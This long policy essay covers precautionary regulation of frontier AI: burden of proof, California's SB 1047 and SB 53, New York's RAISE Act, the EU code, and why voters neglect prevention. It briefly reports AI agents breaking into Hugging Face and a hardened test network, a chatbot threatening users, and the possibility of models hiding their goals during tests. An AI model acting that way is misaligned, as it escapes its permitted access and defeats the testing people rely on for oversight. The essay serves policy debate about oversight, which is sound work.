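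This weakens the contrast with blanket precaution but doesn't remove it. A ban on more capable models helps only if those models are the source of the danger, while expert staff help whether the trouble comes from new models, old models or the people using them. The test about naming the threat should therefore be treated as a matter of degree. Other things being equal, a government should prefer the measure that still works when more of its assumptions are wrong.

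Baum also points out that threats are rarely completely unknown. Officials should use what they do know. *The shape of ecosystem management to come* (Seidl, 2014) recommends that managers target a particular risk when they can predict it and know how to handle it, and build resilience when they can't. Applied to AI, this would mean specific measures against AI-assisted hacking, for which there is already a concrete warning, and more general preparations for the loss of human control.

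### New powers and measures that grow

A government with the power to respond quickly to an AI disaster can also misuse that power. Marchant and Stevens include emergency authority among their tools for resilience. Winter and Bullock deliberately leave it out, although they accept that a real emergency might require it. They cite the dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic. They think the government used powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies against an American company because of its position in a contract negotiation.

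Most of what Winter and Bullock propose would be harder to abuse. Being able to test models well doesn't give an agency the power to punish anyone. But confidential reports would give officials sensitive information about companies they might want to pressure. Winter and Bullock rely on oversight by elected branches of government, which in the United States means Congress and the White House. As their own example shows, White House oversight offers little protection when the administration itself is misusing its powers. Most of the protection would have to come from Congress and the courts.

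Small measures can also grow into broad ones. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that a government trying to keep powerful models out of the wrong hands will need ever stricter controls as the technology becomes cheaper, and they ask supporters of such restrictions to say in advance where they would stop. The same question applies to hedges. Winter and Bullock describe audits as the next step after disclosure and reporting. An agency with auditors, reports and legal authority could start licensing models much more easily.

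The history Kapoor and Narayanan give doesn't show that such growth is inevitable. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill that originally would have made it a crime to publish bomb-making instructions online. The version that eventually passed applied only to people who knowingly helped with a crime. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software, but removed those restrictions after court rulings and executive decisions. But Kapoor and Narayanan also link terrorist attacks with dynamite to a lasting expansion of government surveillance.

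Winter and Bullock argue against strict early rules partly because regulation is hard to reverse. The same concern applies to their own proposals, since agencies and reporting duties also tend to last. Their best answer is that an unprepared government may panic when a danger becomes obvious and impose broader controls. A legislature could reduce the risk that an agency's powers gradually expand by requiring a new vote before the agency moves from collecting reports to auditing companies, or from auditing to licensing. But an agency that had to wait for a vote would respond more slowly to a fast-moving disaster.

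## How much evidence AI rules should require

A legislature that requires a new vote before an agency moves from collecting reports to auditing or licensing still has to decide how much evidence is enough to approve the change. Sunstein's scale is a natural place to start. It moves from research to disclosure to controls as the evidence gets stronger, but Sunstein didn't say who would have to prove what at each step. The table shows one way to fill that in for AI and includes strong precaution for comparison.

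| Response | What the government must show | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Research | The harm is plausible enough to study | Nothing, unless it volunteers to help |
| Disclosure | The harm is plausible, and developers know things about it that outsiders don't | Report what it knows and what it does about the danger |
| Controls | The harm is likely and serious enough for the restriction to be worth its cost | Meet a stated standard, such as passing a test |
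| Strong precaution | The harm is possible | Stop until it has shown that the model is safe |

Only strong precautionary rules require the developer to prove safety. A company complies fully with a disclosure rule by reporting its test results, whether they are alarming or reassuring.

The burden of proof can decide the outcome when evidence is scarce, though it matters little when evidence is plentiful. Suppose officials put the chance that a model is dangerous at 10 percent. Under one law, the government may restrict the model only if evidence raises that figure to at least 50 percent. Under another, the developer may release the model only if evidence lowers it to 1 percent or less. The best available test gives a bad result three times as often for dangerous models as for safe ones, and a good result three times as often for safe models as for dangerous ones. A bad result then raises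 the chance of danger to 25 percent, and a good one lowers it to about 3.6 percent. Neither result meets either law's standard, so whatever the test finds, the developer can release the model under the first law but not under the second.

If the test's results were 20 times as likely for one kind of model as for the other, the chance would move to 69 percent or to 0.6 percent. Both laws would then lead to the same decision. Better tests therefore make it matter less who bears the burden of proof.

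Sunstein's scale accounts only for the strength of the evidence, but the size of the harm and the cost of the measure should count too. Sunstein himself writes that a 1-in-100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves extremely serious attention. The scale is a useful rule of thumb because disclosure usually costs less than control, but the order can change when it doesn't. For example, requiring a company to secure a model's files is a control, but it may require less evidence than a disclosure rule that forces the company to reveal trade secrets.

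### The evidence dilemma

The scale works best when evidence accumulates faster than the danger grows, and with AI it may not. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, describes systems that improve rapidly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is difficult to assess. This creates the evidence dilemma, in which a government risks acting too early or too late. The report doesn't recommend a particular policy.

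Part of the delay arises because tests before release have become less reliable, but developers also hold much of the evidence. According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of their most capable models. Most such efforts were voluntary, so a company could leave out whatever it preferred not to discuss.

A rule that produces evidence can ease the dilemma. In the earlier example, a disaster costs $1 trillion if the government waits and $250 billion under blanket precaution, which costs $150 billion even without a disaster. If the chance of disaster is 10 percent, the average loss is $100 billion from waiting and $160 billion from blanket precaution, so a government with only those options should wait. Suppose a reporting rule would reveal the danger in time in half of the cases where it is real, and the government would then switch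 to blanket precaution. The average loss falls to $62.5 billion, so the rule is worth up to $37.5 billion. This calculation leaves out false alarms, but a reporting rule would have to be very expensive or very uninformative to cost more than it saves.

### The dispute over evidence-based policy

In the 2024 essay *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued that governments should hold "highly committal" policies to a high standard of evidence about the risks they address. They wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that of existing technology. For example, removing a poison recipe from a chatbot protects few people if anyone can find it in a library. They also called for a plan that would match policies to different conditions. Bommasani and 19 co-authors developed the case in *Science* in 2025, arguing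 that evidence should inform policy and that policy should help produce evidence faster.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), a response to the 2024 essay, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue that requiring too much evidence can block the rules that would produce it. They also argue that existing evidence is biased, partly because companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes.

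A record of safe use can mislead too. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986, and Casper and colleagues say those successes led engineers to neglect warnings. If one flight in ten ended in disaster, nine successes in a row would still happen 39 percent of the time.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how developers go about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that limited understanding can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules, which cost less and help people understand the risks. They list 15 such measures, including a government research institute, registration of models, outside risk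 assessments, protection for whistleblowers and incident reports. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine by February 2025, while Britain and the United States had each adopted only the institute.

Their main argument is convincing, but two of their supporting arguments are weaker. They compare calls for more evidence about AI with the tobacco industry's calls for more research in the 1960s. But tobacco companies were disputing existing evidence, whereas evidence of mass casualties from AI was thin in 2024. They also note that five of the essay's 17 authors had company ties that it did not disclose. That is a fair complaint, but it doesn't show that the essay's argument is wrong.

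Casper and colleagues also go too far in calling the downside of registration practically negligible. For instance, a government file describing how each developer protects its models would interest foreign spies. Their list only partly addresses this, by asking companies to describe their security in general terms.

Both groups would let governments require some disclosure now and ask for strong evidence before a ban. They differ more over measures in between, such as compulsory outside audits, which cost more than a report but don't stop anyone from releasing a model. At least six contributors to the *Science* article, including Fei-Fei Li and Dawn Song, also worked on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which led to a disclosure law of the kind that Casper and colleagues recommend.

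### SB 1047 and the reasons for its veto

California had first tried something stricter with SB 1047, a 2024 bill covering models that cost over $100 million to train. Its main provisions would have required developers to test these models for safety, undergo an outside audit every year and keep the ability to shut the models down promptly (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a weapon.

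The evidence for that kind of harm was mostly forecasts. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress told Governor Newsom that there was little scientific evidence of it. In his veto message, Newsom agreed that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he wrote that its approach must be based on "empirical evidence and science". He also objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost without considering whether people used them in high-risk settings. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), from the technology trade association CCIA, similarly attributes the veto to the bill's breadth and its poor fit to actual risks.

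Newsom's point about evidence is a reasonable objection to the limit on releases, but not to the tests and audits, which would have supplied some of the evidence he wanted. His point about size is partly right, as DeepSeek's cheap model soon showed. Casper and colleagues agree that cost and computing power are poor measures of danger, but they argue that there may be no better ones until governments can evaluate models well. They would accept a crude threshold for paperwork but demand careful analysis before using one to restrict releases, whereas SB 1047 used the same threshold for both.

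### The disclosure laws in California and New York

Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. According to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025), the law builds on the California report, which called for grounding AI policy in empirical research. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's approach, in which developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check the claims. Singer and colleagues present the law as an answer to the evidence dilemma because it should generate evidence for later rules.

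New York's RAISE Act began closer to SB 1047. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on condition that the legislature amend it, and by March 2026 it closely matched California's law, according to *The new frontier* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. New York therefore moved down Sunstein's scale from control to disclosure. A change in the evidence can't explain the move, since signs of danger from AI were increasing during those months.

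The table compares the two laws. The penalties come from Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Most other details come from Longterm Wiki's *SB 53* and Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
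|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | The same |
| Developers with the most duties | Those with over $500 million in annual revenue | The same |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and reports on models, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers | Register with the state, publish a safety framework and reports on models, and report critical incidents |
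| Time allowed for an incident report | 15 days, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Both laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Neither sets a safety standard that a model must meet before release. The fines are small, since $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. Illinois passed a similar law in mid-2026 with some additional requirements, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026).

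California's SB 53 failed to capture an important piece of evidence in its first year. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. New York's definition suggests why, since it counts a loss of control as a critical incident if it causes death or bodily injury. If one escape in 50 injures somebody, dozens will typically go unreported before a state with that threshold receives its first report. Near misses are the most useful evidence a disclosure law could produce, since they reveal a danger before anyone dies. Senator Wiener argued after the breach that California should have adopted SB 1047, but nobody has shown that the bill would have prevented the breach. Requiring reports of harmless escapes would be a much smaller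 change than adopting that bill.

California may be moving in that direction. Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that OpenAI asked the state in August 2026 to expand SB 53's safeguards. The next month, Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations on broader incident reporting, mandatory independent checks and kill switches. Independent checking is the least developed part of "trust but verify". Moses notes that one new California law creates a voluntary audit system and another will register auditors from 2029, but neither requires developers to be audited.

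New York will exempt its incident reports from the state's public records law. Companies may report more candidly if competitors and journalists can't read the reports, but outside researchers then can't learn from them. Casper and colleagues suggest giving officials the full documents and the public a redacted version, which seems better than complete secrecy.

### The EU code and government testing

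The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with duties in the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers that sign the chapter agree to assess dangers such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of human control, to protect their models from theft, and to report serious incidents. They must also decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and hold back any model that exceeds the limit.

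The code therefore includes a control, but the developer largely chooses the standard. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the underlying duties with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $300 million, compared with $1 million for a violation of SB 53.

The EU has also been more open about acting before harm has occurred. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, traces the AI Act's approach to the precautionary principle in the EU's treaties. But the code itself does not require developers to prove that a powerful model is harmless before releasing it.

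Government testing bodies belong mainly to the research step of Sunstein's scale. Britain set up its AI Security Institute without first passing an AI law, and relied on developers to let the institute test their models. Such a body places little burden on developers and can be useful whether or not AI turns out to be dangerous. It also strengthens the other measures, because officials can check what developers disclose and base controls on a test that the developers did not design. The Zero Energy results, for instance, are much better evidence about hacking than any argument available when Newsom vetoed SB 1047. But a testing body can only warn, so somebody else must have the power to act on its results, and a developer can keep it from finding anything by refusing access.

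### Hedges, blanket precaution and everything between

Testing bodies meet most of the criteria for a hedge, such as limited cost and usefulness in many possible futures. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act also qualify as hedges, but they are worse at catching unexpected dangers because they define in advance what counts as a catastrophe.

SB 1047, the original RAISE Act and the EU code combine testing or reporting with a limit on releases, which places them between hedges and blanket precaution. Their burden depends on how often the limit applies. SB 1047 would have required developers to avoid unreasonable risk, a lower standard than proving safety. It was therefore wrong to describe the bill as either a ban on advanced AI or just a transparency measure.

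In September 2026, negotiators on a draft US Senate bill wanted to give the federal government power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). How precautionary that power would be depends on the burden of proof. It would be an ordinary control if officials had to show that a model was unsafe, but blanket precaution if they could block every model until its developer proved it safe.

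Given the evidence as of December 2026, Sunstein's scale supports different responses to different dangers. Models have broken into a hardened test network and AI-assisted attacks are increasing, so the evidence on hacking is strong enough to justify some controls, such as limits on who can use a model with its cyber safeguards switched off. For catastrophic loss of control, there is good evidence of early warning signs but not of the catastrophe. That supports compulsory near-miss reporting and independent testing, while the case for stricter measures depends more on how bad the outcome would be. The American state laws require too little in both cases.

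### The case against even light rules

Some critics oppose even this much regulation of frontier AI. In a 2019 report against the precautionary approach, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argued that most new technologies do far more good than harm. It said governments should let innovation proceed and deal with problems as they arise, because rules based on speculative fears slow the development and use of AI. This is a sensible starting point for low-risk software such as a spelling checker, but it is less persuasive for frontier models, because the safety of most technologies gives little information about a rare one that could cause a catastrophe.

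The economist Bronwyn Howell argues more specifically in the AEI paper that regulators built their risk-management methods for older kinds of AI, and that these methods don't suit large language models, whose uses nobody can fully foresee. A published safety framework might then list the known dangers and give the public false confidence about the rest. Howell would rather regulate particular applications. That suits medical products, but it would do much less about a model that helps criminals break into computers, because hacking isn't an application that any regulator approves. Incident reports reduce the problem Howell describes, because they can reveal harms that nobody predicted.

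In *Law Proofing the Future*, the legal scholar Gregory Dickinson argues that governments rarely need new laws for new technologies. He describes a cycle in which people marvel at an invention, come to fear it and then restrict it, with examples from the printing press to comic books and video games. He argues that laws targeting one technology soon become outdated and that agencies are slow to revise them. He would rely instead on general law, such as contract law, criminal law and the rules on compensation for injuries, which judges can adapt case by case.

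Dickinson's best recent example is a Mississippi law that requires social media companies to verify users' ages. The small network Bluesky stopped operating in the state because of it, while its much larger competitors could afford to comply. SB 53 largely avoids that problem because its heaviest duties fall only on large developers. His warning about outdated laws applies better to the California and New York laws, which both rely on a computing threshold that more efficient training methods could soon make useless.

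General law also requires evidence, which it can discourage companies from producing. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that an injured person's lawyer could use written records of possible dangers in court. A developer that follows this advice will record less about its models' faults, and victims will find it harder to prove their cases. A duty to document risks would therefore help the courts that Dickinson trusts.

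Not all opponents of regulation agree with Howell and Dickinson. Frazier and Thierer, in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, object that costly rules in a few states would hold back AI across the country. But AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls compulsory transparency "the right starting point", because AI changes too fast for more detailed rules. The states have also made their laws more alike, so a developer that complies in California has less extra work to do in New York.

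### When disclosure comes too late

People who worry about sudden harm have the opposite complaint, that reporting deadlines are too long. GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours per break-in against the Zero Energy network. An attacker that fast could complete four attacks in a row within the 72 hours that New York allows for a report, and 23 within California's 15 days. California's 24-hour limit for imminent danger is better, but the developer must first notice the danger.

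Lawmakers then need time to respond. California bills usually take effect the following January, so Moses expects an ordinary bill to come too late if AI advances very quickly.

Delay greatly reduces the value of disclosure. In the reporting example above, the rule was worth up to $37.5 billion because it gave the government a timely warning in half of the dangerous cases. If the warning comes in time in only 5 percent of those cases, the average loss is $96.25 billion and the rule is worth just $3.75 billion. The rule may still be worth having, but it leaves nearly all of the danger in place.

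A legislature could shorten the delay by deciding in advance what evidence will trigger a control. A law might say that if an independent tester finds that a model can break into a hardened network without help, the developer must restrict access to its hacking abilities until defenders have had three months to prepare. The legislature would debate the standard of evidence before anyone knew which company would fail the test. The restriction would take effect without another vote, so it would be faster than ordinary disclosure, and it would impose little burden if no model reached the threshold.

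A rule triggered by evidence of danger works only if testers can measure the danger before it causes harm. They can do this reasonably well for hacking. They may not be able to do it for a model that conceals its goals during tests, because a safe model and a dangerous one would both produce clean results. No standard of evidence can settle what to do about that kind of danger. A government would have to decide whether the possible loss is large enough to justify controls without a warning, given the harm those controls might do.

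## Whether precaution can last when no threat is visible

A government that adopts controls without a warning has to keep them in force while nothing happens, perhaps for decades. Developers immediately have to pay for tests, hospitals have to wait for new models, and both notice the burden. If the controls work, they prevent a disaster, but nobody can name the people they saved, and the result looks the same as if the danger had never been real.

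Waiting longer does little to help voters tell a successful precaution from a false alarm. Suppose a danger has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster each year, and a precaution halves that chance. The probability of ten years with no disaster is about 82 percent without the precaution and 90 percent with it, so a quiet decade is only weak evidence that the precaution works. It would take nearly 300 quiet years for the evidence to favour the precaution by 20 to 1.

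Support for the precaution can fall even among voters who reason correctly. Someone who starts out thinking this danger is as likely to be imaginary as real should lower their estimate that it is real to about 38 percent after 50 quiet years under the precaution. Someone who forgets that the precaution was in force will lower it to 27 percent. Politicians have another reason to lose interest, since they bear the burden of the precaution now and may have left office before it prevents anything.

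### What American voters rewarded

The best evidence on whether voters reward prevention comes from American storms, floods and fires. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) combined county results from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with records of federal spending and disaster damage. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control. They then measured how each county's vote changed as its spending changed, after allowing for national swings. This removes the effect of lasting differences between counties, such as party loyalty or flood risk.

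When disaster relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points there, and each additional vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

The neglect of preparedness was expensive. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a 1 percent increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.1 percent. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, while preparedness spending was only $670 million over two cycles. An extra $6.7 million of spending therefore prevented about $49 million of damage, or more than $7 for each dollar. The return rose to about $15 when they included later cycles and allowed for interest and for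 flood defences wearing out.

The study's margin of error implies a return of about $1.60 to $13 in the first cycle, so preparedness seems to have paid for itself, but the $15 figure is much less certain. That figure is also an average over past projects, so if the government chose the most urgent ones first, the next dollar would prevent less damage.

Healy and Malhotra also tested why voters ignored preparedness, and the results don't fit well with the idea that voters overlook prevention because they can't see its success. If voters were just unsure which president deserved the credit, they should have rewarded projects that one administration had started and finished, but they didn't. They didn't reward larger projects either. Relief spending won votes when it went directly to individuals, but not when it paid for something shared, such as clearing debris. Because only 0.4 percent of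 preparedness spending went to individuals, the study can't establish whether voters would reward prevention that benefited them personally. Most AI precautions are shared goods, so they would face this problem even if everyone knew they worked.

Other research is more favorable to voters. Gasper and Reeves (2011) studied elections from 1970 to 2006 and found that voters punished presidents and governors for severe weather damage, but responded far more strongly to what those officials did about it. This is reassuring about relief but not about prevention, because the officials were acting after the damage. The article *Learning about voter rationality* warns against inferring irrationality from such patterns. A sensible voter may well respond to a flood because it shows how competent the government is, while a flood wall shows very little about competence until there is a flood. If that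 is the explanation, educating voters about their biases won't create support for prevention.

### The tragedy of the uncommons

In a tragedy of the commons, people who share a resource each have a reason to overuse it. A fishing fleet that takes too many fish, for example, catches fewer every year, and its owners can see why. Societies can overcome this problem by learning from experience. *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) describes a different problem, the mismanagement of rare catastrophes, which offer little or no experience to learn from. Wiener attributes this mismanagement to three causes.

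The availability heuristic makes a catastrophe that nobody remembers seem unlikely. People are also numb to large numbers. In a 1997 experiment by the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues, people thought it more worthwhile to save 4,500 lives in a refugee camp of 11,000 people than in a camp of 250,000. If the death of a billion people feels only ten times as bad as the death of a million, people will undervalue protection against the larger disaster by a factor of 100.

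Wiener's remaining cause is weak deterrence. If a company worth $10 billion takes a risk that could cause $1 trillion of damage, it can lose at most 1 percent of that amount, so the threat of being sued gives it much too little reason to be careful. After an extreme catastrophe, there would be no courts to sue in and no elections in which voters could punish the officials responsible.

Wiener concludes that the best argument for precaution against such catastrophes is that nobody can learn from them, rather than that they are uncertain. For AI, this argument applies more strongly to an irreversible loss of control than to hacking. Companies learn from each break-in, so a government can make some mistakes about hacking and correct them.

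### Neglect before a disaster and overreaction after it

Sunstein makes nearly the opposite complaint, that fear leads people to demand too much precaution. The two accounts are compatible because they mostly describe different times. Sunstein's examples tend to be dangers people can picture vividly, often because of a recent event. Wiener makes the same distinction, writing that the public worries more than experts about familiar, salient risks but less than experts about rare catastrophes.

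Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 1 percent a year, but people act as if it were 0.1 percent before one happens and 5 percent just after. Before the disaster, they wrongly reject a cheap measure that is worth having at any chance above 0.5 percent. Afterward, they wrongly adopt an expensive measure that is worth having only if the chance is above 2.5 percent.

American policy has followed this pattern at times. Healy and Malhotra suspect that the government paid too much attention to airline security after the attacks of September 2001. Experts had called California's levees a time bomb before Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, but Californians didn't approve $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control until the next year. In late 2006, 30 percent of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees and pumps as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only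 2 percent named flood protection as their top concern. The questions differed slightly, but hardly enough to explain the drop. Most disasters don't produce even a brief response. Healy and Malhotra found that preparedness spending in a county didn't rise significantly after damage there.

*Policy Shock* (2017), a book that Wiener edited with Edward Balleisen, Lori Bennear and Kimberly Krawiec, examines what governments did after oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises. The responses ranged from cosmetic changes that disguised inaction to new agencies and stricter standards. A crisis gives a government the opportunity to change its rules but doesn't determine which rules it chooses. After Fukushima, Germany closed reactors, while France kept its own and tested them for similar weaknesses.

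One chapter of *Policy Shock* compares temporary commissions of inquiry with permanent safety boards, such as the one that investigates American plane crashes. A permanent board already has staff and methods when a crisis comes, and it keeps working after the public loses interest. Most countries have no such board for AI. Without one, the first inquiry into a serious accident would probably start while legislators were already drafting a response.

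### The year 2000 problem, pandemics and asteroids

Many old computer programs stored years as two digits, so in 2000 they would have treated the year as 1900. The US Department of Commerce estimated that American businesses and governments would spend about $100 billion on repairs. On 1 January very little went wrong, and many people concluded that the danger had been a hoax. But some computers did fail, including one at a hospital in Sheffield, England, that miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women.

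The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that much of the money spent on Y2K repairs was wasted, because schools, small businesses and whole countries that had done little also had few problems. These places may have benefited from software that others had already repaired, and many of them depended less on computers. The comparison is good evidence that the least urgent repairs weren't worth their cost, but banks and power companies could hardly have left their systems alone. The Y2K effort had advantages that most precautions lack. Engineers could get a concrete warning by setting a clock forward and watching a program fail, and the work needed support only until a fixed date.

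Pandemic preparedness has no fixed deadline. In the early 2000s, after the anthrax attacks, the main US federal grant for state and local health emergencies was about $940 million a year. By 2019 it had fallen to $675 million, even before adjusting for inflation. The federal government gave out tens of millions of protective masks during the 2009 flu pandemic and never fully replaced them.

A disaster doesn't always create lasting support for precaution. COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans, yet Congress never funded most of the $65 billion preparedness plan that the White House proposed in 2021. By September of that year, according to Kaiser Health News, at least 26 states had passed laws that permanently weakened the powers of public health officials. In 2025 the federal health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. People remembered the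 closed schools as well as the deaths, and many blamed the precautions.

Asteroid defence has lasted much better, although no asteroid is known to have destroyed a city. In 1998 NASA accepted a goal from Congress of finding, within ten years, 90 percent of nearby asteroids at least a kilometre wide, and reached it a little late. In 2005 Congress added a target of finding 90 percent of those at least 140 metres wide by 2020. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit.

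Even this programme got some help from visible events. Astronomers watched a comet hit Jupiter in 1994, and in 2013 a small asteroid exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured about 1,500 people. NASA's yearly budget for the search then doubled from about $20 million to $40 million. A legal target was not enough either, since astronomers had found less than half of the 140-metre asteroids by the 2020 deadline. But the programme survived long periods without any event because it cost little, restricted nobody and produced discoveries that astronomers wanted anyway.

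### From Bletchley to the Paris Call

In November 2023 Britain held the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic harm. The Paris summit in February 2025 focused on investment in AI and access to it. Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement. Britain objected that the statement didn't address national security enough, so its refusal was not a rejection of precaution. That month Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

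Successful precautions are hard to see, but that can't explain all of this, because governments had adopted hardly any AI precautions that could succeed. Competition with China and a new American administration probably mattered more. But no AI disaster occurred during those 15 months to strengthen the case for precaution, and governments had to weigh warnings about a future catastrophe against promises of immediate investment.

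The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the European Union's AI Act, took effect in July 2026 and postponed the duties on high-risk AI systems, such as hiring tools. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, these duties will now apply from December 2027 and August 2028 instead of August 2026 and August 2027. The European Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed weren't ready, which is a respectable reason for delay. The amendment did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models.

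The same amendment banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, and the ban began to apply in December 2026. European legislators therefore delayed broad duties meant to prevent possible harms while banning something that already had identifiable victims. Wiener's argument would lead us to expect this, although these may also have been the right priorities.

In November 2026 France tried again to get an international agreement. According to The Next Web, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and neither the United States nor China signed it. The promise of outside testing is more specific than the warning at Bletchley, but far fewer governments made it, even though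 the evidence of danger had grown since.

### Attempts to override American state laws

The disclosure laws in California and New York have had to survive federal attempts to override them. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate removed it 99 to 1. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that EPIC has contested every federal attempt to override them since then. EPIC argues that no president or agency can erase these laws, which would leave Congress as the body that could replace them.

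Later proposals combined overriding state laws with some federal regulation. A bipartisan House draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July some of the same legislators introduced the FRONTIER Act. Its requirements for the largest developers include independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A draft Senate bill went further by giving AI companies a legal duty of care, but Stan notes that it too would have overridden state laws.

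None of these bills got far before the November elections. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills had passed committee by mid-September but none had reached the House floor. Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the Senate negotiations had stalled by the end of that month. Both states' laws still stood in early December.

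A federal law that overrides state AI laws wouldn't necessarily weaken precaution. If it made audits compulsory, it would require more than either state does and would cover developers nationwide. But Congress could remove the state laws now in exchange for federal duties that it later fails to fund or renew. Legislators could reduce that risk by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement takes effect.

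### Broad approval and low priority

Opinion polls seem to contradict the idea that people neglect dangers they haven't experienced. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Navigator Research, 2026) found in October that 66 percent of Americans wanted more AI regulation and 12 percent wanted less. Majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents wanted more. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent of adults held that view in September, and that about eight in ten thought keeping AI under human control should be a high government priority.

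When a pollster asks about one issue alone, people can call it important without weighing it against others. In a May survey, 77 percent of voters called AI regulation extremely or very urgent (Balara (2026), in *Fox News Poll*). But Navigator Research found that Americans ranked AI below inflation and the economy, even though a growing number wanted Washington to give it priority. In the autumn, about eight in ten voters wanted the next Congress to make the cost of living one of its top priorities, and about seven in ten said the same about ending the war with Iran (Sanders and Catalini (2026), in *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*).

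Congressional staff don't seem to expect AI to be a top issue for voters. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional aides which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterm elections. Of those aides, 93 percent chose inflation and 6 percent chose AI or data centres.

A large majority can lose to a small minority that cares more about the issue. Suppose AI policy decides the votes of 1 percent of the people who want more regulation and 10 percent of those who want less. These rates are invented, but with Navigator's figures, they mean that a politician who opposes regulation loses about 0.7 percent of all voters and gains 1.2 percent. Campaign money can widen the gap.

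Neither party has made the issue its own. In Labow's poll, 39 percent of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, and a July survey by the Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51 percent agreed with neither party on AI policy. A party could therefore win votes by taking up AI safety, but so far neither party has lost many by neglecting it.

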